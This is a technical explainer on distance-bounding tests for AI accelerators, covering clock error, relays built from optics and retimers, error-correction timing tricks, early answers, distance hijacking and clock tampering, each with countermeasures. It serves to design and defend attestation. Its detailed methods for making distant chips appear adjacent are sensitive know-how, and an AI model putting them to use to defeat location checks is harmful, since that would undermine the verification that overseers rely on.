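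A clock that counts in fine steps can still be inaccurate, because the length of a cycle changes. During a long matrix multiplication on an H100, *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) recorded clock rates between about 1,201 and 1,558 MHz as the chip managed its power and temperature. A count of 100 cycles could therefore mean 83 nanoseconds or 64, which changes a distance estimated from round-trip time by almost 3 m. Measuring tools can change the rate too. Nvidia's profiler holds the GB200's clock at 1,094 MHz by default, according to *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026), although the chip can run at 2,062 MHz. Converting those cycles at the higher rate would underestimate the elapsed time by 47%. An owner might also alter the clock on purpose.

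One way to check a timer is to add a known delay and see whether the measurement changes by the same amount. In *GPU-Initiated Communication* (2026), the responding side waited an extra 50 microseconds, and the measured round trips grew by 49.6 to 50.3 microseconds. An error below 1% is good enough for studying network software, but a round-trip error of 0.4 microseconds corresponds to 60 m of distance. A proximity test would need the same check with a delay of a few nanoseconds, which an extra metre of cable would add.

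The timer is one of the easier sources of error for a chip designer to control. A dedicated counter with a steady 2 GHz clock would measure time in steps of half a nanosecond, much finer than the uncertainty about the other chip's timing.

### What repetition can and cannot remove

The time measured in any one round is

*t* = 2*d*/*v* + *p* + *j*,

where *d*, *v* and *p* are the distance, signal speed and processing delay as before, and *j* is jitter, the random delay from queues, clock crossings and similar causes. Jitter changes from round to round, while the distance and the basic processing delay stay the same.

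Averaging *n* independent rounds divides the random error by √*n*. If jitter has a standard deviation of 5 nanoseconds, the average of 100 rounds is uncertain by 0.5 nanoseconds. The fastest round often gives a better estimate, because queues can only add time. If queuing delays average 20 nanoseconds and follow an exponential distribution, in which short waits are common and long ones rare, the fastest of 100 rounds will exceed the true minimum by an average of 0.2 nanoseconds.

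That works well when both chips are honest and nobody interferes, but a relay could exploit it with one lucky guess. The timing chip can prevent this by running 1,000 rounds of Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, requiring every answer to be correct and at least 49 to arrive within a tight limit. A relay could forward most of the challenges and return correct answers late, but it would have to produce 49 answers within the limit, each with a 3/4 chance of being right. Its chance of success would still be 1 in 1.32 million. If one honest round in ten avoids the queues, honest chips will produce about 100 quick answers and pass almost every time, provided transmission errors are very rare.

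No number of rounds separates the distance from the processing delay, however. Repetition only gives a better value for the sum 2*d*/*v* + *p*.

Alpay and Alpay's timing measurements were highly repeatable but reveal little about distance. They timed memory reads on a busy RTX 5090 GPU for six hours. The average for each processing unit typically varied by only 0.09 cycles, or about 0.04 nanoseconds at that chip's clock rate, equivalent to half a centimetre. But a read took about 360 cycles, or 146 nanoseconds, and the total alone doesn't show how much of that time was due to wiring and how much to logic.

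The processing delay also depends on the chip's settings. *GPU-Initiated Communication* describes how the time for several network operations changes with the GPU's clock rate. One method of issuing a message took 2,929 cycles plus a constant 0.27 microseconds, which works out to 1.9 microseconds at 1,845 MHz and 6.1 microseconds at 502 MHz. A time limit long enough for the slow setting would leave a chip at the fast setting 4.2 microseconds to spare, enough for light to travel more than 600 m and back.

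The manufacturer could calibrate each chip by measuring its delay over a cable of known length, at several temperatures and voltages, and include the result in the chip's attestation certificate. The remote verifier would then know that chip's delay instead of a range for the whole model. But the calibration would no longer apply if the owner later replaced the responding circuit.

### Two chips 5 cm apart

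Signals in a circuit board travel at about 15 cm per nanosecond, half the speed of light. A signal between two chips 5 cm apart therefore takes 2 × 5/15, or about 0.7 nanoseconds, to go there and back. Suppose genuine responding chips take between 90 and 100 nanoseconds to process a challenge, and the remote verifier does not know a particular chip's exact time. The timing chip then has to accept any total response time up to 100.7 nanoseconds.

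An owner who controls only the cables can look for a chip that takes 90 nanoseconds. That leaves 10.7 nanoseconds for the signals, and in that time a relay working at the speed of light could cover 1.6 m in each direction. The 10 nanoseconds of uncertainty account for 1.5 m of this, and the 0.7 nanoseconds allowed for the board account for the other 10 cm.

An owner who can replace the responding circuit with one that answers instantly gains the full 100.7 nanoseconds, enough for the signal to travel an extra 15.1 m each way. *Low-Power Distance Bounding* (Ranganathan, Danev and Capkun, 2014) makes the same conversion for a radio responder with a 100-nanosecond delay and gets 15 m. Only a faster honest chip would reduce this distance, because better calibration measures the honest chip's response time more precisely without shortening it.

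| Object | Approximate size | Time for light to cross it and return |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator board | 30 cm | 2 nanoseconds |
| Server tray | 90 cm deep | 6 nanoseconds |
| Rack | 2 m tall | 13 nanoseconds |
| Row of 25 racks | 15 m long | 100 nanoseconds |

With a gain of 1.5 m, the owner could move the responding chip out of its tray and into a neighbouring rack, since racks are about 60 cm wide. With a gain of 15 m, the owner could move it to the far end of a row of 25 racks, which could hold 1,800 accelerators at 72 per rack. To show that two chips share a board, the remote verifier would have to limit the total slack to about 2 nanoseconds.

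The same calculation for the NVLink measurement gives an uncertainty of 3.3 m, even if the remote verifier knew the 2,196 nanoseconds to within 1%. A dishonest chip with instant logic could appear almost 330 m closer than it was. A test built from ordinary GPU software might therefore detect that an honest chip had moved to another building, but it could not show that a dishonest chip was in the same hall.

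### A responder beside the link pins

Most of the delay in the NVLink measurement comes from treating the challenge as ordinary data, which has to pass through the link protocol and the memory system before a program can react. A dedicated responder beside the pins where the link enters the chip would bypass these steps.

During setup, the chip's secure processor would calculate the two registers of Hancke and Kuhn's protocol and load them into the responder. The link would then pause its normal traffic. Each challenge bit would go straight from the receiver to a pair of gates that select the answer, and the answer would leave through the transmitter. The timed path would involve no packets, queues or memory reads.

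The remaining delay would come mainly from the receiver and the transmitter. By Das Sharma's figures, it would be less than 10 nanoseconds on a PCIe-type link, so an owner whose circuits responded instantly would gain less than 1.5 m. With UCIe-type circuits, the delay would be under 2 nanoseconds and the gain under 30 cm. The gates might add a few hundred picoseconds. The timing chip's own receiver and transmitter also add delay, but the chip can measure it by sending a bit directly from its transmitter to its receiver, and an owner cannot shorten that delay without subverting the chip.

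To do better than the standard figures, the responder would have to connect to the link before the deserialiser, which takes 2 nanoseconds to collect a 64-bit word at 32 gigabits per second. That delay is unnecessary if the responder needs only one bit. The fastest links also need elaborate signal processing to recognise bits that the cable has distorted, so the timed phase might have to run at a lower speed that a simple receiver can handle.

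A bit rate that is too low would give an attacker another advantage. Avoine and colleagues describe a receiver that reads each bit at its middle, while an attacker with better equipment reads it after a tenth of its duration. The attacker gains 0.4 of a bit period, which is 0.4 nanoseconds, or 6 cm, at one gigabit per second and 6 mm at ten gigabits per second. A rate between these two would probably be reasonable.

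Chiplet links have the shortest delays but don't reach far enough. Das Sharma gives UCIe's maximum range as 25 mm in a standard package and 2 mm in an advanced one, so it cannot join two accelerators 5 cm apart. DQIndia's *UCIe Consortium intros 3.0 spec with 64 GT/s performance and enhanced manageability* reports that version 3.0 extends UCIe's sideband, a separate channel for control messages, to 100 mm and adds priority messages with the predictable delays that calibration needs. But the sideband is meant for chiplets within a package and carries whole packets, so it would need a new one-bit mode and a connection between packages.

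### Lessons from radio responders

Radio engineers have been reducing the same delay for more than a decade. Ranganathan and colleagues compare several designs. Nils Tippenhauer built a complete system with radio pulses 2 to 3 nanoseconds long, and its responder took about 100 nanoseconds to combine a challenge with a secret bit. Gerhard Hancke's design for contactless cards needed about 40 nanoseconds. His prototype could confirm that a card was within 1 m if the card was trustworthy, but only within 11 m if it was not.

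In 2010, Kasper Rasmussen and Srdjan Čapkun reduced the delay to about a nanosecond with a responder that shifts the incoming signal to a different frequency channel and sends it straight back without interpreting the challenge. The choice of channel carries the answer. A dishonest responder with no delay would appear only 15 cm closer than it is.

This circuit is fast, but its answer does not depend on whether the challenge was 0 or 1, so it cannot run Brands and Chaum's protocol or Hancke and Kuhn's. A dishonest device could also give a nearby accomplice its list of answers in advance. To prevent simple replays, the responder still has to decode the challenges, store them and report them after the timed phase. A later design by Ranganathan and colleagues mixes analogue and digital circuits so that the challenge selects the answer. It takes about 3 nanoseconds, which would let a dishonest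 device appear 45 cm closer than it is, and it works with protocols of Hancke and Kuhn's type.

Their 2014 design separates the distance measurement from the processing delay. The timing device sends a chirp, a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily, and the responder reflects it. By the time the reflection returns, the outgoing wave has moved to a higher frequency, and the difference between the two frequencies is proportional to the travel time. The responder answers by switching the reflection on or off within fixed time slots. The measured travel time doesn't depend on how long the responder takes to choose, so a dishonest responder gains nothing by computing its answer faster. An attacker who detects challenges early can still shorten the measured distance somewhat.

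The 3-nanosecond design seems the most useful of these ideas for accelerators, because a chip that selects between two stored answers needs neither a frequency shift nor an echo. Rasmussen and Čapkun's method saves the time that a radio needs to decode a challenge, but a simple wired receiver can recognise a bit in a fraction of a nanosecond. Reflection would be awkward because the receivers on fast links contain resistors that absorb the incoming signal to stop echoes from disturbing the next bits.

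A link standard would still have to define a timed mode, and manufacturers would have to build it into the chips at both ends. UALink already lets the two devices on a link exchange short control messages, for example to request a device's identity, without involving the layers above. These messages could set up a test, but they are unsuitable for the timed bits because they go through the same framing and error correction as other data.

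In a large cluster, the neighbour at the other end of an accelerator's cable is usually a switch, so a responder beside the pins would measure the distance to the switch rather than to another accelerator. Two such measurements can still limit how far apart two accelerators are. If each is within 1.5 m of the switch, they are at most 3 m apart. However, the switch would need its own key and a trustworthy timing circuit, and the remote verifier would have to protect one more device in the owner's building from tampering.

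## How can a relay make two distant chips look adjacent?

In mafia fraud, both chips are honest, and the owner controls only what lies between them. Suppose the owner moves the responding chip, B, to another rack and puts a small "near box" in its place, at the end of the original cable from the timing chip, A. A "far box" sits next to B, and a fast channel joins the two boxes. During setup, the boxes forward nonces and signatures unchanged with no deadline to meet, but relaying is harder in the timed phase.

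Relays of this kind already work against car keys. Francillon, Danev and Capkun built wired and wireless relays that let an attacker open and start a car whose key is somewhere else, and tested them on ten models from eight manufacturers (*Relay Attacks on Passive Keyless Entry and Start Systems in Modern Cars*). The relays forwarded the raw signal, so they worked regardless of the car's modulation, protocol or encryption. Help Net Security's *Thieves can pull off keyless car theft in under a minute* describes pairs of thieves who now steal cars this way with cheap radio gear.

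### One bit's journey

A challenge bit passes through both boxes on its way to B, and the answer passes through both on its way back. The relay's electronics therefore add their delay four times. If *r* is the delay of one pass through one box, the round trip takes

*t* = 2*d*/*v* + *p* + 4*r*.

The size of *r* depends mainly on whether the relay converts the signal into bits. *Researchers successfully hack into automobiles using passive keyless systems* (2011) explains that most relays of the time converted the radio signal to digital form and back. This took microseconds, which could keep a car from opening. Francillon's group kept the signal analogue and cut the delay to nanoseconds.

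On a cable, the owner can also choose between a digital and an analogue relay. The digital option is a retimer. Microchip's announcement of its XpressConnect retimers (2026) gives a pin-to-pin delay of less than 12 nanoseconds. An analogue relay only amplifies the waveform and uses it to drive a laser or a radio transmitter. A reasonable estimate of its delay is half a nanosecond per pass, mostly from a few centimetres of wiring.

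The table follows one bit to a chip 6 m away and back, using the 5-nanosecond processing delay from the eight-round example.

| Step | Retimers and fibre (nanoseconds) | Analogue boxes and radio (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Near box passes on the challenge | 12 | 0.5 |
| Challenge travels 6 m | 30 | 20 |
| Far box delivers the challenge | 12 | 0.5 |
| B answers | 5 | 5 |
| Far box passes on the answer | 12 | 0.5 |
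| Answer travels 6 m | 30 | 20 |
| Near box delivers the answer | 12 | 0.5 |
| Total | 113 | 47 |

The limit in that example was 10 nanoseconds, so A rejects both. Real cables also go around corners, and every extra metre of fibre adds 10 nanoseconds to the round trip. The owner has to keep the relay very short or save time somewhere else.

### Reading early and committing late

To send a bit, the sender holds a voltage or a tone for a whole bit period, and many receivers add up the signal over that period to average out noise before determining the bit's value. A relay built with such receivers would add a delay of one bit period in each direction, because one box could start sending a bit only after the other had finished receiving it.

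Clulow and colleagues describe two ways around this. In early detection, the attacker's receiver picks up a signal *m* times cleaner than an ordinary receiver needs, and decides the bit's value after 1/*m* of the bit period. In their simulated example, deciding after a fifth of each bit gave the wrong value for one bit in ten. In late commitment, which they call deferred bit signalling, the attacker's transmitter stays silent for most of the period and then sends *m* times the normal amplitude during the last 1/*m*, so a receiver that adds up the signal over the period gets the same total as it would from a normal bit.

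A relay can do both, and then needs 2/*m* of a bit period to carry a bit in one direction, whereas an honest sender connected directly to an honest receiver needs a full period. The relay therefore saves (1 − 2/*m*) of a bit period each way, or 1.6 bit periods per round trip when *m* = 10. Even perfect equipment could not save more than two bit periods per round trip.

Hancke and Kuhn (2008), in *Attacks on Time-of-Flight Distance Bounding Channels*, tried late commitment on two commercial radio receivers. One let the attacker gain about 22 microseconds. A radio signal travels about 6.6 km in that time, so a relay could put the responder about 3.3 km farther away, given the round trip. The other, a reader for radio tags, allowed a gain of only 2.5 microseconds because its amplifier capped the signal strength, so the attacker could not save all the signal energy for a final burst. Receivers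 that sample each bit several times and take a majority vote have a similar weakness, since the later samples can outvote the earlier ones.

They propose making each bit as short as possible and sampling it once, as early as possible, during the timed phase only. This makes the channel less reliable, so the protocol has to tolerate more errors. Radio designers still face this trade-off. *Time for Change* (Anliker, Camurati and Čapkun, 2023) analyses a proposed ranging standard in which each bit takes 32 nanoseconds but its pulses occupy only 8. This spacing makes the bits easier to decode while keeping the window for early detection and late commitment short.

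### A bank card on a long wire

The closest precedent for accelerators is a relay attack on payment cards, because a card's chip exchanges bits with the terminal through metal contacts. In *Keep your enemies close*, Drimer and Murdoch (2007) built a relay against Chip & PIN, the British card system. They replaced the insides of a second-hand payment terminal and wired a counterfeit card to a laptop. In their scenario, a customer pays for lunch at the fake terminal while an accomplice inserts the counterfeit card at a jeweller's. Two laptops forward every command and reply between the jeweller's terminal and the customer's card over Wi-Fi, and the customer's card approves the purchase of a diamond. They tested the equipment on a live shop terminal, with the consent of the merchant and the cardholder, and the transaction went through.

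The system barely limited how long a response could take. Transactions on a handheld reader for online banking still succeeded when Drimer and Murdoch added a three-second delay between command and response. In that time a signal could travel 450,000 km, farther than the Moon, and back.

A stricter time limit on the existing commands would not have solved the problem, because most of what a terminal sends is predictable and a relay can collect the card's replies in advance. Timing helps only for the command that contains a fresh nonce, and a relay can gain time even there. At the card's highest clock rate, a bit lasts 74 microseconds, and the receiver is supposed to sample it in the middle. A relay that reads each bit at its start and commits to a value just before the middle gains half a bit, or 37 microseconds, in each direction. That is enough time for the signal to reach a card 11 km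 away.

Drimer and Murdoch found that a relay can save much more time by changing the order of the data. The timed command is about 30 bytes long, and the card supplies a list that tells the terminal how to arrange them. If the list is unsigned, the relay can substitute one that puts the nonce near the beginning. The counterfeit card reads the nonce there, and the fake terminal moves it back to its proper place near the end of the command it sends to the real card. This saves about 27 milliseconds, roughly 360 times as much as the half-bit trick saves in a round trip. They equate this saving with 8,035 km, which is again the total path, so the real card could be about 4,000 km away.

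Their defence adapted Hancke and Kuhn's protocol to a wire. They built it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure, and believed it was the first complete implementation of a secure distance-bounding protocol. The timing side ran at 200 MHz and the card side at 1.56 MHz, slow enough for a cheap card. The card could still answer quickly because it did not wait for its own next clock tick. Instead, the timing side sent a clock edge shortly after each challenge, and this edge made the card read the challenge and select a bit from one of two 64-bit registers. The card then waited briefly for the selector to settle before sending the answer. Otherwise, the wire could briefly carry the other register's answer to the previous challenge, which the attacker must never see.

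One tick at 200 MHz is 5 nanoseconds. Drimer and Murdoch give the resolution as 1.5 m, the distance light covers in one tick, but halving that for the round trip gives 75 cm. They tested lines of 2 m, 1 m and 30 cm, with both sides of the protocol on the same FPGA. Over 30 cm of circuit board, sampling the answer 15 nanoseconds after the clock edge was too early, but 20 nanoseconds worked. The signal travelled for only 4.3 of those 20 nanoseconds. The card's deliberate delay took 8, and the FPGA's input and output circuits added several more.

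Drimer and Murdoch estimate that an attacker who used every trick would have to be within about 6 m. This looks cautious, because only 25 nanoseconds passed between the challenge appearing on the wire and the sampling of the answer. In that time, light can reach a point at most 3.75 m away and return. Both limits are far tighter than 450,000 km. The circuit used less than 0.5% of the FPGA.

The tested terminals could also drive a signal through 2 m of cable, although a card sits only a few centimetres away. A deliberately weak transmitter would make a plain extension cable unreliable. Between accelerators, the same measure would force the owner to add an amplifier, which is cheap but adds some delay.

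### Why blocks matter more than bits

Clulow and colleagues draw four design principles from their attacks. A protocol should use a fast medium and single-bit messages, as discussed earlier, and represent each bit with the shortest possible symbol. It should also tolerate many wrong bits, because a short symbol carries little energy. Sending single bits rules out blocks of data and any form of error correction.

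Fast serial links have very short symbols. PCIe 6.0 sends a pulse every 0.03 nanoseconds, and each pulse carries two bits. A relay that gained two pulse periods per round trip would make the responding chip appear about 9 mm closer. That is negligible compared with the distance between racks, and a short cable produces few errors anyway.

The same links fail badly on the requirement to send single bits. PCIe 6.0 sends data in 256-byte blocks, each with 236 bytes of data, 6 of link control, 8 for detecting errors and 6 for correcting them (Das Sharma, 2023, *PCIe 7.0 Specification*). A block takes 2 nanoseconds to transmit over 16 lanes, or 32 over one, and the receiver collects the whole block before using any of it.

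A relay that copies such blocks bit by bit gains nothing from this wait, because B waits just as long without one. The owner can do better by exploiting error correction. Suppose A puts its challenge at the start of an otherwise predictable block and sends blocks on a fixed schedule. The far box can start sending B a block before the challenge reaches it, with a guess in the challenge's place. Meanwhile, the near box reads the real challenge and passes it on, and the far box calculates the block's last 14 bytes to match the real value. If the guess was wrong, B's error correction repairs it as if it were damage on the line.

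In this way the far box can wait until byte 242 to commit to something that A sent in byte 1. On a single lane that gains about 30 nanoseconds. The near box can do the same to A with the answer, so the total gain is 60 nanoseconds, or 9 m of separation. On 16 lanes the total is just under 4 nanoseconds, or 57 cm. This attack is a deduction from the layout of the block, and it would need custom hardware. But on one lane it gains a thousand times more than the tricks with individual pulses. UALink's blocks, which last 25.6 nanoseconds on one lane, would allow a similar attack.

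Stock traders already use hardware that starts replying to a message before all of it has arrived. Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) describes firms that begin sending at the first bit of a market-data packet, up to 100 nanoseconds before the price and quantity arrive. If the data is uninteresting, they change the destination address while still sending, so that a switch discards the reply. For the most active products, about ten firms react within 43 nanoseconds of the minimum that the exchange's equipment allows. These connections run at 10 gigabits per second, several times slower than a lane between accelerators, but an owner with a state's resources could probably build a faster version.

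A protocol designer can remove most of the gain by putting the challenge and the answer at the end of the data, just before the check bytes. Drimer and Murdoch recommend the same position for the nonce in a card payment. Encrypting the whole block would also help, because the boxes could not predict the rest of it. Both chips would then have to decrypt during the timed phase, however.

Blocks also leave slack because an answer that is ready just after a block has started has to wait for the next one, up to 32 nanoseconds on one lane. The time limit has to allow for the longest wait, but an owner could restart B's link until the blocks lined up with almost no waiting, and use the time saved to cover up to 4.8 m of extra distance.

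Retransmission is the other source of delay. Das Sharma puts the delay for resending a damaged block at about 100 nanoseconds, so a time limit that allowed for it would let a relay hide about 15 m of extra distance. The limit doesn't have to allow for it, because only about 5 blocks in a million need resending. A timing chip that rejected every late answer would fail an honest 49-round test about once in 2,000 attempts.

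The one-bit responder beside the link pins avoids all of these problems. The remaining gain is at most two bit periods, which is 30 cm at one gigabit per second and 3 cm at ten. This favours the upper end of the bit rates suggested earlier.

### How far can the relay reach?

If *T* is the time limit and *g* is the time that the relay regains, the responding chip can be at most

*d* = *v* × (*T* − *p* − 4*r* + *g*) / 2

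away. Everything now depends on how *T* − *p*, the time left after the chip's own processing, compares with the delay of real equipment.

Equipment for long links is easy to buy. *Making Protocol Effects Explicit* (2026) models large clusters with plain copper up to 2 m, copper cables with built-in electronics up to 5 m, and fibre beyond that. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (2026) predicts that optical links between racks will become more common, because copper's reach shrinks as signalling rates rise. In 2025 PCI-SIG, the consortium that maintains PCIe, published the first standard way to run it over fibre. Shah (2026), in *Computex 2026 Demo*, describes a PCIe 6.0 connection that can span 50 m of fibre before the delay begins to affect the protocol. The round trip through that fibre takes 500 nanoseconds. An ordinary link will keep working and show no sign that the other chip has moved,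 just as the bank reader kept working despite three extra seconds of delay.

PCI-SIG's design has a retimer at each end of the fibre, so a bit passes through a retimer four times in a round trip. At Microchip's figure of 12 nanoseconds per pass, that takes 48 nanoseconds. Linear optics leave out this digital stage. Dell counts four signal processors along a standard optical link and two along a linear one, where only the chips at the ends have them. *Linear Pluggable Optics* (Ramachandra and Rezaie, 2026) lists lower delay as one of the main advantages, with more bit errors and a shorter range as drawbacks. A linear module is in effect a mass-produced analogue relay box, and the table uses the estimate of half a nanosecond per pass for it. None of the table's columns includes regained time.

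| Time left after processing (nanoseconds) | Ideal relay at the speed of light | Linear optics and fibre | Retimed optics and fibre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75 cm | 30 cm | Does not fit |
| 10.7 | 1.6 m | 87 cm | Does not fit |
| 50 | 7.5 m | 4.8 m | 20 cm |
| 100 | 15 m | 9.8 m | 5.2 m |

The 5 nanoseconds come from the eight-round example, in which honest chips have up to 50 cm of cable between them. No commercial extender would help the owner in this example. Linear optics would reach only 30 cm, and even a single retimer in a copper cable would use 24 nanoseconds per round trip. The owner could move the chip only with a custom relay close to the physical limit, and that relay's 75 cm reach would hardly get the chip out of the rack.

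The 10.7 nanoseconds apply to the two chips 5 cm apart whose processing delay could be anything from 90 to 100 nanoseconds. In that case, a relay using linear optics could allow one of the chips to be in the next rack. With 100 nanoseconds to spare, any of this equipment would work. Because 100 nanoseconds is less than 5% of the NVLink round trip that Shen and colleagues measured, a test built on ordinary GPU software would have to be accurate to within a few per cent to catch a relay made from off-the-shelf parts.

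The owner can also gain time by removing retimers that the time limit allows for. PCIe permits up to two on a link, and a remote verifier who accepts such links has to extend the limit to match. Two of Microchip's retimers add 48 nanoseconds per round trip. They are about 80% faster than the specification requires, which implies that it allows around 60 nanoseconds per pass, or 240 nanoseconds per round trip through two retimers. An owner who replaced the retimers with an ideal relay could move the chip 7.2 m farther away if the time limit included 48 nanoseconds for them, or 36 m if it included 240. The remote verifier would do better to test only pairs of chips with a direct cable between them.

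## How can a dishonest chip or clock shorten the measured distance?

A relay has to carry each challenge to the distant chip and bring back the answer. In distance fraud, a dishonest responding chip instead sends its answer before the challenge arrives. If the answer reaches the timing chip just after the challenge has left, the two chips seem to be side by side, even if they are in different cities. A faster responding circuit can shorten the measured time by no more than the processing delay, but an early answer can hide any distance. However, the chip has to send that answer without knowing the challenge.

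### Answering too early

Hancke and Kuhn describe a simpler version of Brands and Chaum's protocol, in which the responding chip returns random bits that don't depend on the challenges, then signs the lists of challenges and responses at the end. This still stops a relay, but a dishonest chip can always pass by sending its bits early and waiting for the real challenges before it signs. In *Design of a Secure Distance-Bounding Channel for RFID*, Hancke (2010) therefore requires every answer to depend on its challenge.

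In the full protocol, the chip commits to its secret bits in advance. An early answer is then correct only if the chip has guessed the challenge, which happens with probability 1/2 per round and (1/2)ⁿ over *n* rounds.

A dishonest chip has better odds against Hancke and Kuhn's protocol. The chip holds both registers before the timed phase begins, and in about half of the rounds they contain the same bit. In those rounds it can send the correct answer without waiting for the challenge. In the others it has to guess. Its chance of answering correctly in each round is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4, the same as a relay's, though for a different reason. *Security Analysis of two Distance-Bounding Protocols* (2011) derives the general formula for another protocol: if the two possible answers agree with probability *q*, an early answer is correct with probability (1 + *q*)/2.

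In the eight-round example, the registers agreed only in rounds 4 and 7, so the chip would have had a 1 in 64 chance of guessing the other six answers. *Privacy in RFID and mobile objects* (2013) gives a way to calculate this chance for more complicated protocols, in which answers depend on earlier challenges. It counts the challenge sequences that a prepared list of answers would fit, then divides by the total number of sequences, which is 2ⁿ for n rounds. In the example, the list fits 4 of the 256 possible sequences, which also gives 1 in 64.

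A dishonest chip may also be able to choose registers that agree more often. Hancke and Kuhn let the two chips send their nonces in either order, and neither nonce has to be unpredictable. These rules are enough against a relay, which does not have the key. But if the responding chip sends its nonce last, it can first calculate the registers for many nonces and pick the one that makes them agree most often. About one nonce in a million makes the registers agree in at least 41 of 49 rounds. The chip then has to guess at most eight answers, so its chance of passing rises from 1 in 1.32 million to at least 1 in 256. The protocol can prevent this by having the responding chip send its nonce first and the timing chip reply with an unpredictable one.

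### Lowering the odds

Early answers succeed less often if the registers are filled with bits that agree less often. If the bits never agree, the dishonest chip's chance of passing falls to 1/2 per round, but a relay that has obtained one answer in advance can then compute the other and always passes. In general, if the bits agree with probability *q*, for *q* up to 1/2, the dishonest chip passes each round with probability 1/2 + *q*/2 and the relay with probability 1 − *q*/2. These add up to 3/2, so lowering one raises the other by the same amount.

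Brands and Chaum's protocol avoids this trade-off because its final signature exposes any challenges a relay invented. If two accelerators added a similar message to Hancke and Kuhn's protocol and used registers that always differ, 20 rounds would be enough against both attacks. In *Distance bounding facing both mafia and distance frauds*, Trujillo Rasua, Martin and Avoine (2014) propose a protocol for small contactless devices that reduces both risks and tolerates transmission errors. Accelerators hardly need it, because they can easily run more rounds.

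The timing chip can also vary the pauses between rounds. A distant chip that answers early then has to guess when the challenge will leave as well as what it will be. If the pause varies randomly by up to a microsecond and the timing chip accepts answers only within 10 nanoseconds of the challenge, an early answer arrives at the right moment about once in a hundred rounds. Varying the pauses works only if the timing chip can detect when no answer has been sent. Otherwise, a dishonest chip on a wire could hold the line at one voltage, and the timing chip would read that voltage as an answer whenever it sampled the line. Hancke recommends signals that distinguish a 0, a 1 and silence.

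### Borrowing a neighbour's answers

If an honest chip nearby will answer for a distant chip, the distant chip does not have to guess. *Distance Hijacking Attacks on Distance Bounding Protocols* (Cremers, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2012) calls this distance hijacking and describes a basic attack on Brands and Chaum's protocol.

1. An honest neighbour sends its commitment to the timing chip and answers all the challenges on time.
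2. The neighbour then reveals its secret bits and signs the list of challenges and answers.
3. The distant chip blocks this last message, signs the same list with its own key and sends it on with the neighbour's secret bits.

The commitment, answers and signature all pass the timing chip's checks, so it records the neighbour's distance as the distant chip's. Nothing in the timed bits identifies the chip that sent them. The neighbour follows the protocol throughout and does not cooperate with the attacker.

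Cremers and colleagues found such attacks on 10 of the 19 protocols they examined, including all three versions of Brands and Chaum's protocol and the frequency-shifting design by Rasmussen and Čapkun. Hancke and Kuhn's protocol resisted because its timed answers depend on a key that the timing chip shares with one particular responding chip. A neighbour without that key answers wrongly half the time.

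One obvious repair, combining each answer with the chip's identity by exclusive-or, fails. If the identities of the neighbour and the distant chip differ in *k* bits, a radio attacker only has to guess the answer bits in those positions and drown out the neighbour's signal there, which works with probability (1/2)ᵏ. The identities of accelerators with consecutive serial numbers might differ in a single bit. The repair would be even weaker between accelerators, because an owner who controls the cable could insert a small circuit that inverts the answer in those positions, without guessing.

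Encrypting the untimed messages also fails to fix the problem. The distant chip can pose as a timing device to the neighbour and as a responding chip to the real timing chip, with a separate encrypted connection to each. It forwards the neighbour's commitment, lets the neighbour answer the real challenges, and signs the result. Encryption protects each connection but does not show that the timed bits came from the chip at the other end.

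The repairs that work use cryptography to connect the chip's identity to the timed answers. The chip can include its identity in the commitment, along with its secret bits. The distant chip then can't make its own commitment to the neighbour's bits, because it learns them only after the timed phase. The answers can instead depend on a hash of the identity and a secret nonce. Neither repair needs an extra message.

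This attack is convenient in a data centre because a rack contains dozens of honest chips and the owner controls the network that carries their signatures. Suppose the owner subverts 36 of the 72 accelerators in a rack and moves them to another hall. With the unrepaired protocol, the owner could use one honest chip still in the rack to supply the timed bits for all 36, one after another. The owner would not need a fast relay, because every timed bit would come from a chip in the rack. The remaining chips would not help the owner with the repaired protocol or with Hancke and Kuhn's.

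That protection depends on the chips running only one test. Cremers and colleagues show that every distance-bounding protocol, including Hancke and Kuhn's, may be open to hijacking if honest chips nearby run a different protocol. A firmware update that added a new test but left the old one enabled could create this weakness.

### Speeding up the responding chip

An owner may be able to change a chip's timing without altering its logic or keys. Bank cards and radio tags, for example, get their clock signal from the reader. In *Keep your enemies close*, Drimer and Murdoch consider a card that needs about 100 milliseconds for an encryption step. A clock 1% faster saves a millisecond, which they equate with 300 km. That is the signal's round trip, so the card could be 150 km away. Even if the calculation took a fixed time, sending 11 predictable bytes 1% faster would save 98 microseconds, or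 nearly 15 km of separation.

Hancke and Kuhn carried out such an attack on a contactless token and got its response 10 microseconds early, enough to hide 1.5 km. They also note in their 2008 presentation that some receivers derive their clock from the incoming data, so an attacker can speed them up by sending the data faster. Receivers on fast serial links also derive their clock this way, but they tolerate only small deviations.

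An accelerator usually generates its fast internal clocks from a slower reference on the circuit board, and the owner can replace that reference. A 20% faster clock would shorten a 5-nanosecond processing delay by 0.8 nanoseconds, which reduces the measured distance by 12 cm. It would shorten a 100-nanosecond delay by 17 nanoseconds, which reduces the distance by 2.5 m. If the whole 2,196 nanoseconds of the NVLink measurement scaled with the clock, the distance would shrink by 55 m.

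Hancke and Kuhn suggest a simple filter on the clock signal that keeps a radio tag from running at twice its normal speed, but it would not block an increase of a few per cent. Their clockless circuit for choosing the answer removes the clock from the timed path. Drimer and Murdoch warn that cooling a card could still shorten the deliberate delay before it answers, and Hancke makes a similar point about delay circuits in general. Their remedy is to make the delay so short, perhaps under a nanosecond, that the timing device can treat it as zero.

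### Slowing down the timing chip

The timing chip measures a round trip by counting ticks of its own clock. If the clock runs slowly, the chip counts fewer ticks and reports too short a time. At 80% of the proper speed, it measures a 150-nanosecond round trip as 120 nanoseconds. The chip still counts correctly and signs the result with its genuine key, so the attestation doesn't reveal the error. In *Security Analysis and Implementation of Relay-Resistant Contactless Payments*, Boureanu, Chothia and colleagues observe that a rogue reader trivially defeats distance bounding, and they tie the measurement to a trusted hardware component. This component prevents a reader from inventing a time, but it also needs a clock the owner can't change.

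The effect depends on which chips share the altered clock. In the table, the chips are 7.5 m apart in free space, the normal processing delay is 100 nanoseconds, and each clock should tick once per nanosecond. The timing chip subtracts 100 ticks for processing and converts the remaining ticks into distance.

| Clocks | True processing time (nanoseconds) | True signal time (nanoseconds) | Ticks counted | Calculated distance |
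|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 100 | 50 | 150 | 7.5 m |
| Timing chip at 80% speed | 100 | 50 | 120 | 3 m |
| Both chips at 80% speed | 125 | 50 | 140 | 6 m |
| Responding chip at 125% speed | 80 | 50 | 130 | 4.5 m |
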